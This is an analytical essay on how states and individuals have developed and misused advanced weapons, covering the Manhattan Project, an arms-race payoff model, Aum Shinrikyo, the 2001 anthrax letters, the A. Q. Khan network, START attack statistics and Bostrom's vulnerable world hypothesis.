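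British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not treat that as final while any doubt remained. Investigators can rarely remove all doubt about a secret programme, because if they find nothing, they may have missed something. In November 1944 Allied investigators in Europe, who had seized German documents and inspected laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

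The American work accelerated, according to IEER, a US energy and environment research institute. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience at that point. He had worked on the bomb to stop Hitler from using one, and he sailed for home on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that Groves had also shocked him in March 1944 by remarking over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing about forty years later and did not claim to remember the exact words.

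Rotblat says that the colleagues who shared his doubts most often stayed on the bomb project because they were curious whether the theory was right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most scientists, in his view, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, which kept his colleagues from hearing his argument for stopping.

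Officials had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan and expected heavy casualties in an invasion. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should win the war sooner and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. On 31 May, after Germany's defeat, a committee advising Truman on the bomb also wanted to keep that lead, and expected another country, presumably the Soviet Union, to build a bomb eventually.

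Money probably mattered too. The project had spent about $1.3 billion by the end of 1944, according to monthly accounts quoted beneath Wellerstein's article. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

In May 1943 senior officials favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target for the atomic bomb, partly because they thought Germany would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. But in December 1944 Roosevelt asked Groves whether he could bomb Germany as well, although Groves later told Truman that Japan had always been the expected target.

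In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb in an uninhabited area and warned that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race. Truman's advisers had already discussed a demonstration and rejected it. They thought the bomb might fail, or the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area.

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August. The City of Hiroshima puts the deaths there at about 140,000 by the end of that year, and estimates for both cities together exceed 210,000. An early Japanese count, which left out the missing, recorded 78,000 killed in Hiroshima and 27,000 in Nagasaki, according to Atomic Archive's *How Many Were killed*.

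### An arms race in numbers

Two states can end up armed even if both would prefer that neither was. Suppose each must decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how much one state values each outcome, with higher being better. The rival's values are the same from its own side.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 1 |
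| State arms | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, arming gives a state a payoff of 4 and holding back gives it 3. If the rival arms, arming gives 2 and holding back gives 1. Arming is better either way, so both states arm and each gets 2, although each would have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help, because a state would gain by arming even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

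Now suppose that arming alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the weapon is hard to use or would turn other countries against its owner. A state should then hold back if it expects its rival to do so, since 3 is more than 2.5, but it should still arm if it expects its rival to arm, since 2 is more than 1. The right choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival will hold back.

- Holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p* on average.
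- Arming is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p* on average.

Holding back is better when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A state that is 60% sure its rival will hold back gets 2.2 on average from holding back and 2.3 from arming, so it arms. At 70% the figures are 2.4 and 2.35, and it holds back.

In this second version, both states want the same outcome but can still miss it because neither is confident enough in the other, so reassurance matters. A promise may not be enough, since a state that planned to cheat would promise too. Letting inspectors in, or giving up equipment that has no civilian purpose, gives a rival better evidence because it would set such a state back.

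A state can also make misplaced trust less dangerous. If it would notice its rival's programme early enough to respond, holding back alone might be worth 1.5 instead of 1. It would then need to be only half sure that its rival will hold back too. Good intelligence and defences can therefore make restraint easier, even if they don't change the rival's intentions.

The first set of numbers fits American behaviour in 1944 and 1945 better than the second, because the United States went on arming after it learned that Germany had not. This is weak evidence, though, since the United States was also at war with Japan and worried about the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union did both arm. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, and at the peak of the Cold War there were about 70,000 nuclear warheads, according to the philosopher Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

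### States that gave weapons up

The possibility that a rival will build a weapon is not always enough reason for a state to build one. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, as Bostrom notes, although many others have the money and the scientists to build them. Some states have also given up weapons they had already made.

South Africa built six atomic bombs, mostly in the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled after he took office in 1989. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk did not disclose the bombs to the public until 1993. One explanation is that the security threat had faded, since Cuban troops had agreed to leave Angola and the Cold War was ending. But de Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and many observers suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a successor led by the African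 National Congress. The timing fits all three explanations, so it cannot show which mattered most.

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in November 1969, after more than 25 years of developing them. President Richard Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers doubted that the weapons were much use in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that cheap biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries threaten the United States.

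Nixon seems to have thought that holding back was better whatever the Soviet Union did, so he did not need to trust it. That was fortunate, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing the 1972 ban.

The political scientist Sagan (1996) argues in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons* that security is a "dangerously inadequate" explanation. South Asian Voices summarises his three models. A state may want the bomb for protection, or because politicians and government agencies benefit from it at home. It may also seek or refuse the bomb to express what kind of country it wants to be. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a reply, compares several countries and finds that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security concerns shape them too.

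The reply is probably right that few states start such a costly programme without an enemy in mind. But if security counts as the cause whenever a politician mentions a threat, the security theory can explain almost any decision. Sagan's domestic model is more useful for explaining why programmes last. After the First World War, a poll found Americans overwhelmingly opposed to chemical weapons, yet the Chemical Warfare Service kept generous research funding. Crowley attributes this partly to lobbying by the gas industry and partly to veterans who thought gas had shortened the war.

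Another objection is that military bureaucracies often resist new technology. The US Navy was slow to adopt radio, and the Pentagon was slow to buy small drones. Falkenhayn had doubts about the chlorine Haber offered him. General John Pershing, who commanded American forces in France, was among the officers who opposed Allied plans to drop gas on cities. When Bush reorganised uranium research in 1940, he removed the military members from the committee in charge.

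This is a strong objection to the idea that armies automatically seize on every discovery, but it is less serious for the four mechanisms. Officers tend to resist weapons that threaten their own branch or their idea of how to fight, so the pressure to adopt them often has to come from outside. The US Air Force, run largely by bomber pilots, cancelled its main long-range missile project in 1947. In 1954 a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann called for an urgent missile programme, partly because of reports of Soviet progress. President Dwight Eisenhower gave it the highest national priority the following year, and the first missiles were ready for use in 1959.

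## What have individuals and small groups done with advanced weapons?

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, came closer than any other private group to running a weapons programme like a state's. It had money, land, laboratories and trained scientists, and its leader wanted to hasten the end of the world. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo killed about 20 people. It also worked for years on biological weapons, which apparently killed nobody.

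### Aum Shinrikyo's money, members and plans

Most of what outsiders know about the sect's biological work comes from interviews and letters collected for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which spoke to former leaders of the sect, including some on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused casualties. They had apparently never questioned members in detail about the biological ones, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study. Danzig's interviewees were describing events from up to twenty years earlier, so some details are uncertain.

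The sect began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. The website of Janja Lalich, a sociologist who studies cults, repeats an estimate that the sect was worth more than $1 billion. It spent only a small part of that on weapons, though Bleek puts the amount in the millions.

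Several of the leaders had good degrees, but many ordinary members had little education. The chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the sect had better research facilities than his university, according to a 1995 US Senate staff statement published by the Federation of American Scientists. The head of public relations had been an engineer at Japan's space agency.

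Asahara first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should start it. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars running for parliament and won almost no votes, and this defeat seems to have prompted the last change. By then members had killed a follower who wanted to leave, and a lawyer and his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks these crimes made later ones easier and tied the inner circle to the sect, since anyone who left could face prosecution.

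Some of the sect's plans were fantasies. Members visited an archive in Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's ideas about earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium. It also bought a Russian military helicopter.

### Years of failed biological work

In 1990 Asahara ordered his followers to make botulinum toxin, a poison produced by bacteria. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the sect made about 450 metric tons of liquid. It had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. The sect sprayed it from trucks anyway, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and a rival religious group's headquarters. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice the spraying.

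That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The arrests led the sect to expect a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. Members went back to biological weapons in 1992. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, they travelled to Congo that October hoping to obtain the Ebola virus, and began working on anthrax.

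Aum Shinrikyo obtained an anthrax strain that veterinarians use as a vaccine, so the strain was very unlikely to harm people. In 1993 the group sprayed it from the roof of a building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

Asahara concluded from these failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

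### The sarin attacks

The sect had meanwhile begun to use chemical weapons as a substitute rather than a parallel project. In its first sarin attack, in March 1994, it tried to kill the leader of the rival religious group Soka Gakkai. The sprayer broke down and contaminated its operators, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

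On 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule in a land dispute involving the sect. Seven people died, and an eighth victim died of her injuries in 2008. The police first suspected her husband, a local man. In December 1994, members also used the nerve agent VX to kill a man they wrongly believed was a police spy.

On 1 January 1995 a Japanese newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near one of the sect's compounds. Members destroyed most of what they had made. In March, expecting a raid, they quickly made more, and on 20 March five of them released it on subway trains during the morning rush hour.

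The casualty counts differ. Zanders gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injured. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites US State Department figures of 12 deaths and about 6,000 people seeking medical care. Olson's 1999 article, also called *Aum Shinrikyo*, gives 12 deaths and just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment. The death toll rose as victims died later, reaching 14 in 2020. The injury figures vary mainly because many people who went to hospital were frightened but had inhaled little or no sarin.

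Police raided the sect's compounds two days after the attack. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in July 2018.

### Why chemistry went better than biology

Danzig's main explanation is tacit knowledge. At the launch of the study he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The sect's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology and had little experience with bacteria, while Tsuchiya was working in his own field, chemistry. The sect could also buy what it needed for chemistry on the open market.

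Secrecy greatly hampered the sect. Its members would not order bacteria from legitimate suppliers because police might have traced the order, so they probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism. They also shelved their programmes several times when they thought the police were close. Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action was very disruptive because the sect overreacted to it.

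The sect's organisation made matters worse. About a dozen members of the inner circle planned the attacks and carried them out, including driving the trucks. Keeping the group small protected the secret but left nobody outside to point out mistakes. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. Haber's institute, by contrast, answered to an army that could see for itself whether a weapon worked.

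Aum's record fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view that experience with organisms matters more than equipment, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the sect also ignored results that anyone could have understood. It sprayed a city with a liquid that hadn't harmed a mouse, or a man who fell into it, which was bad management rather than a lack of laboratory skill. Bleek also blames the sect's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, though he finds so many separate causes of failure that fixing one would probably not have led to mass casualties. A patient group with one experienced bacteriologist might have got further, but it is hard to tell how much further from a single case.

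### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody with far more skill than Aum's biologists sent anthrax spores through the US mail in at least four letters, possibly five. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Eleven had the inhaled form, and five of them died, including two postal workers. One of the Senate's three office buildings stayed closed for about three months.

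The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, a former Army scientist named Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. By then investigators were focusing on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland who had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had carried out the attacks alone.

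Ivins died before trial, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had asked the National Research Council to review its science, and the council's committee reported in February 2011. The committee agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The FBI's genetic tests had linked the spores to a flask that Ivins kept. The committee thought this link was plausible but less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed, because the tests had not ruled out other sources.

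The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had relied on the whole investigation, including Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory before the mailings and his attempts to mislead them. That is reasonable, because few criminal cases depend on one kind of evidence. But the rest of the evidence was circumstantial, and several of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it. He probably did, although the case against him is less certain than most cases that end in conviction.

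The case is still the best evidence of what an insider can do. If the FBI was right, one man working alone succeeded where a sect with millions of dollars had failed, because his employer had given him training, equipment and a dangerous strain. Congress responded by tightening the licensing of laboratories that hold such organisms.

The attacker, the most capable known bioterrorist, was probably either indifferent to mass casualties or wanted to avoid them. The letters to news organisations told the reader to take penicillin, and those to two senators said that they contained anthrax. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins wanted to revive interest in his vaccine research.

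### A. Q. Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had a different kind of access, and he used it to help states. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Enrichment is also one of the two main ways to make material for a bomb. Khan saw confidential designs and learned which European companies sold the parts, and at the end of 1975 he took this knowledge home to Pakistan.

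Pakistan put Abdul Qadeer Khan in charge of its uranium enrichment laboratory and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because of a mistake in serving the summons.

From the late 1980s Khan also sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, through a network of suppliers and middlemen with workshops and offices in Malaysia, Dubai, Switzerland, South Africa and elsewhere. Many of the suppliers were ordinary engineering firms, some of which may not have known what they were making. In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. That December Libya gave up its nuclear programme and handed over equipment and plans for a bomb. It had paid the network as much as $100 million.

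In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said that his government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later withdrew the confession. Many outsiders doubt that he could have shipped so much without help from the army, especially to North Korea, which was supplying Pakistan with missiles at the time. He died in 2021, and no foreign investigator ever questioned him directly. He was clearly an insider in Amsterdam and a state actor in Pakistan, but whether he ran the exports on his own or for the state is still disputed.

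Khan's career shows that one person can save several governments years of work, but also that the buyers need expertise of their own. Libya had oil money and a supplier willing to sell it almost everything, but it never had a working enrichment plant because it lacked the engineers to build and run one. North Korea had its own nuclear industry and made much better use of what it bought. No private group has come close to building a nuclear weapon. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists offered al-Qaeda their services, and its second in command took advice from them. The same review describes the group's attempt to obtain anthrax as mildly serious, badly carried out and without results.

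### Counting the plots

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. The fullest public count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START collects news reports and court records of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by non-state actors with an ideological motive. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports the totals for 1990 to mid-2024.

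| | Number |
|---|---|
| Plots and attacks | 593 |
| Attacks or attempted attacks | 284 |
| Attacks with at least one known death | 65 |
| Known deaths | 546 |
| Known injuries | at least 5,845 |

Fewer than a quarter of the attacks are known to have killed anyone, and the average is about two deaths per attack. For comparison, hijackers using airliners killed almost 3,000 people in one day in September 2001. The total of 546 is uncertain because 28 of the attacks have no reported death count. Researchers using an earlier version of the database, which ended in 2020, counted 980 deaths, which is still a small number for three decades of attacks around the world.

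Most of the attackers used chemicals. Only 28 of the 284 attacks involved a biological agent. Since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin rather than a living organism, and toxins cannot spread from one person to another. The last radiological attack that Binder lists was in 2009, and no individual or small group has attacked with a nuclear weapon.

Insurgents played a larger role in these attacks than the usual picture of a terrorist suggests. At least 122 of the attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. Attacks were most frequent in the early 1990s, when Aum was active; in 2007, when al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq was attacking; and between 2014 and 2017, when Islamic State held territory. Since 2021, all the recorded attacks have been in Russia and Ukraine. Insurgents tend to have more money and safer places to work than terrorist cells, which makes them more like small states.

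The database leaves out purely criminal attacks, which START has begun to count separately. START's first list of these attacks has 71 events, mostly between 2014 and 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Many involved insiders. A criminal group in Hawaii that owned a pest-control company released one of the trade's chemicals in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017.

START also keeps records of 541 individual attackers and plotters, going back to 1932. Twelve people acting alone each killed at least five victims, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and Binder thinks only one had an advanced education. So the deadliest individuals were mostly unskilled people using easily obtained poisons, and their attacks had little to do with new science.

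These figures are incomplete. START uses only public sources, and American courts publish far more than most countries' courts, so American cases are over-represented. China reported 24 events in 35 years, 22 of them by a single group in 1998. Governments may also keep some foiled plots secret, especially the more alarming ones. But an attack that killed hundreds of people would be hard to hide, so the count of large attacks is probably close to complete.

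### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent cases look much like the older ones. Most involve ricin, a toxin found in a common plant.

- In March 2025 an American judge sentenced Jason Clampit, of Arkansas, to eight years in prison for making ricin. He had meant to use it in traps for trespassers, according to Diaz (2025), in *Arkansas man who made ricin gets eight years*. The police learned of it from his sister.
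- In November 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor and two other men. Investigators charged them in May 2026 with plotting to poison people in public places on behalf of Islamic State, according to the Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* (2026). They allege that the doctor had turned his home into a ricin laboratory after a foreign handler promised to make him the group's leader in South Asia.
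- In May 2026 a judge in New York sentenced the Georgian leader of a neo-Nazi group to 15 years for soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for bombs and ricin, The Washington Times (2026) reports.
- In 2026 a grand jury in Ohio indicted a man for possessing ricin. He already had a conviction for a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge, according to K99.1 FM's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026).

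The Indian and Ohio cases are still only accusations. None of the four is known to have killed anyone. The police caught Clampit because a relative spoke up, and they found the Indian doctor with illegal weapons at a motorway toll plaza.

Many more people want to frighten others than to kill them. In November 2026 federal authorities charged an Oklahoma City man over more than 700 letters, many containing white powder, sent to election officials, members of Congress and others since 2024. The powder tested so far was yeast or flour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). Election offices in two states still evacuated. The hoax requires no skill, and it works because people remember the anthrax letters of 2001.

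### Do few people want to, or can few people do it?

There are two common explanations for why mass-casualty attacks with advanced weapons are rare. One is that hardly anyone wants to kill strangers indiscriminately, and those who do prefer guns and bombs. The other is that plenty of people would like to, but the weapons are too difficult to make. Most experts think both are partly true. Which matters more affects the future risk, because better tools would probably lead to more attacks if difficulty is the main barrier, but would have less effect if few people want to use such weapons.

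If 100 groups seriously want to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon over some period, and 1% are able to, the expected number of attacks is one. If only two groups want to and half are able to, the expected number is also one, so the historical record would look the same. But if better tools let every group succeed, the expected number rises to 100 in the first case and only two in the second.

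The best evidence that few people want to carry out such attacks is that people with the skills rarely do. Hundreds of thousands of people have worked with dangerous microbes since 1990, and Ivins is the only one widely believed to have used them in a deadly attack. Plotters also often switch to simpler weapons. Binder counts 32 plots whose members are known to have given up on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 12 of these, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. One Islamic State cell in Sydney switched from a chemical plot to an aircraft bomb plot and back before police stopped it in 2017.

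Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that few individuals or small groups can kill large numbers of people with advanced weapons. It wanted to cause mass deaths and had more money than almost any other such group, but it repeatedly failed to make effective biological weapons. Binder also finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminals with insider access.

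The trend over time seems to count against the idea that ability is the main limit. Since about 2000 the number of ideological plots has generally fallen, even though scientific information became much easier to find and laboratory equipment much cheaper. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* notes that after 2001 several senior American figures expected a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, and it never came. This is only moderate evidence, because police and intelligence agencies also watched far more closely after 2001, and published information may not have helped much if plotters lacked tacit knowledge.

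Motive and ability probably both limit attacks, but for different weapons. Many people could obtain crude poisons and very few use them on strangers, so the limit there is mostly motive, and better tools should make little difference. Ability has mattered more with living organisms that could kill thousands, and a tool that replaced hands-on experience could make a large difference even if very few people wanted to use such weapons. Trials that compare novices working with and without AI measure this ability, but not how many people would want to use it.

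The number of people who want such weapons can also change. Asahara lost faith in biological weapons because his own had failed, and a success might have convinced him, or somebody watching, that they were worth pursuing. If groups choose weapons partly by how well they work, easier tools would increase both the number of people who can use these weapons and the number who want to.

The record is also too short to rule out a substantial risk. No non-state biological attack has killed hundreds of people in the 35 years or so since 1990. If the chance of one were 2% a year, there would be no such attack in 35 years about half the time. Even at 8% a year, there would be none about one time in twenty. In a passage quoted by CNAS, Danzig and colleagues compare dealing with violent sects to Russian roulette, because many prove harmless but some are dangerous.

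## How does misuse by an individual differ from misuse by a state?

States can do far more harm with new science than individuals can, but there are few of them, and most have a lot to lose by using their worst weapons. Individuals and small groups usually lack the means, but there are many more of them, and a few don't care what happens to them afterwards. The danger from states therefore depends mostly on their incentives, while the danger from individuals depends mostly on how many people are capable of an attack.

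The table describes typical cases, and a few groups, such as the wealthy Aum Shinrikyo, are exceptions.

| | States | Individuals and small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Up to billions of dollars and more than 100,000 workers | Usually little money and a few people |
| Number | Fewer than 200, and only some could run an advanced programme | Unknown, but hundreds of thousands of people have worked with dangerous microbes |
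| Usual motive | Security, or an advantage in war | Ideology, grievance, money or attention |
| Visibility | Large sites and purchases, often behind official secrecy | Little to see, but no legal right to keep police out |
| Response to deterrence | Usually strong | Weak in people who expect to die or to stay anonymous |
| Restraint by colleagues | Many people have to cooperate, and some may object | Little or none |
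| Harm so far | Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of deaths since 1990 |

Gas in the First World War and the atomic bombs of 1945 together killed roughly 300,000 people, while START counts 546 deaths in attacks by non-state actors since 1990. States have also killed far more people than non-state actors over that same period. In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus. The US government blamed the Syrian government and counted 1,429 dead. The lowest widely cited count, about 280, is still half of START's total for more than three decades.

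States have also done far more harm than individuals with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found 18 cases of known or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused about 330 casualties each on average, and one attack led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. By contrast, a list of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 includes one death. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

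However, resources do not guarantee a useful weapon. The Soviet biological programme employed about 9,000 scientists at its height, but Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, quotes an expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who wants to kill indiscriminately doesn't need a weapon they can aim and control, as an army does.

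Deterrence works by convincing potential attackers that they would lose more than they would gain. A government has cities, armed forces and its own survival to lose, and other governments can often work out who launched a large attack. An individual may plan to die or hope to stay anonymous, and the FBI took nearly seven years to prepare charges over the anthrax letters. Pressure on a small group can also have mixed results, as when fear of the police interrupted Aum's weapons work but hastened the subway attack.

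A state needs many people to cooperate in building and using a weapon, and any of them may refuse. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some of the crew, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Secrecy weakens this restraint because people can't object to work they don't understand. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what their work was for.

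A lone attacker has no accomplices who might raise doubts, but one who works in a laboratory has colleagues who might notice something. Under US and international guidance, life scientists should watch for risks even without supervision, according to *Unmet Expectations*, a survey at a large research institution. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project whose participants came from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one institute had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour, and only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Most participants thought misuse was much less likely than other criminal or terrorist threats. They may be right, but they could also have seen few cases because they rarely looked for them.

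### Insiders and state-sponsored groups

An insider in a government program has access to some of the state's means but acts on personal motives. If Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefense researcher, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, he did so without the government's orders, so no threat against the government would have deterred him.

Insiders can also use safeguards to do harm. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing the 149 other people on board. But employers know who their insiders are and can vet and supervise them, which nobody can do for everyone who reads a scientific paper.

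State-sponsored groups get weapons or money from a government but make at least some of their own decisions. Yemen's Houthi movement has attacked more than 100 merchant ships since November 2023, using missiles and drones that came largely from Iran. A rebel group could hardly have developed these missiles by itself. This makes deterrence harder, because Iran can deny that it gave the orders and the Houthis have less to lose than a government does. But no government is known to have given such a group a nuclear weapon, probably because it would lose control of the weapon and still risk the blame.

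Efforts to limit biological risks from AI concentrate on weaker actors. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's threshold refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's to novices, and Google DeepMind's to actors with low to medium resources. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who write that the focus on lone attackers with viruses leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

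### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, will produce a nuclear explosion. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret.

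The government could ban research in physics, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Banning the materials would also fail, since glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities, whether out of hatred, for extortion or, in a few cases, just to see what happened. This did not happen because a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, though nobody knew in 1933 that it would.

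Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features:

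- **Limited preventive policing.** No state can reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

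He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly cause devastation. The more harm one attack does, the harder the technology can be to use and still pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could start an epidemic that killed billions, one success would be enough to cause devastation.

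A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a technology gives a few powerful actors a strong reason to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines were hard to find. This made striking first a bad idea. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped largely unharmed, and each side would have known that the other knew this. Two governments that both wanted peace could then have gone to war out of fear.

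Misuse by individuals (Type-1) depends on rare motives among many people, whereas misuse by states (Type-2a) depends on ordinary motives among a few. If only one in a million actors with nuclear weapons would ever launch a first strike, nine nuclear states would pose little danger, but a million people with such weapons would be expected to include one attacker. Making the weapon harder to get would help with Type-1, but in Type-2a the dangerous actors already have it. Removing the advantage of striking first would help there, as would an agreement that both sides trust.

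Bostrom thinks that Type-1 vulnerabilities require much stronger policing within countries, including surveillance on a scale many people would find intolerable, and that Type-2a vulnerabilities require stronger international governance.

### Hanson's and Nielsen's criticisms

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had never seen a data series that showed this trend, though many people claim it for guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that one person acting alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by theoretical lethality. Sandberg found that the heaviest weapons need large support teams, and saw no strong trend in the damage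 that small actors do.

Kelly's claim is too strong, because nobody could have crashed an airliner 200 years ago. However, the Germanwings co-pilot could do it only because an airline had put him at the controls. The falling number of plots in START's records is consistent with Hanson's broader point. But a technology like easy nukes would probably arrive suddenly, and nobody would have predicted Hiroshima from the destructive power of earlier bombs. The lack of an upward trend is therefore good evidence that small groups are not steadily becoming more dangerous, and weaker evidence about what the next discovery will do.

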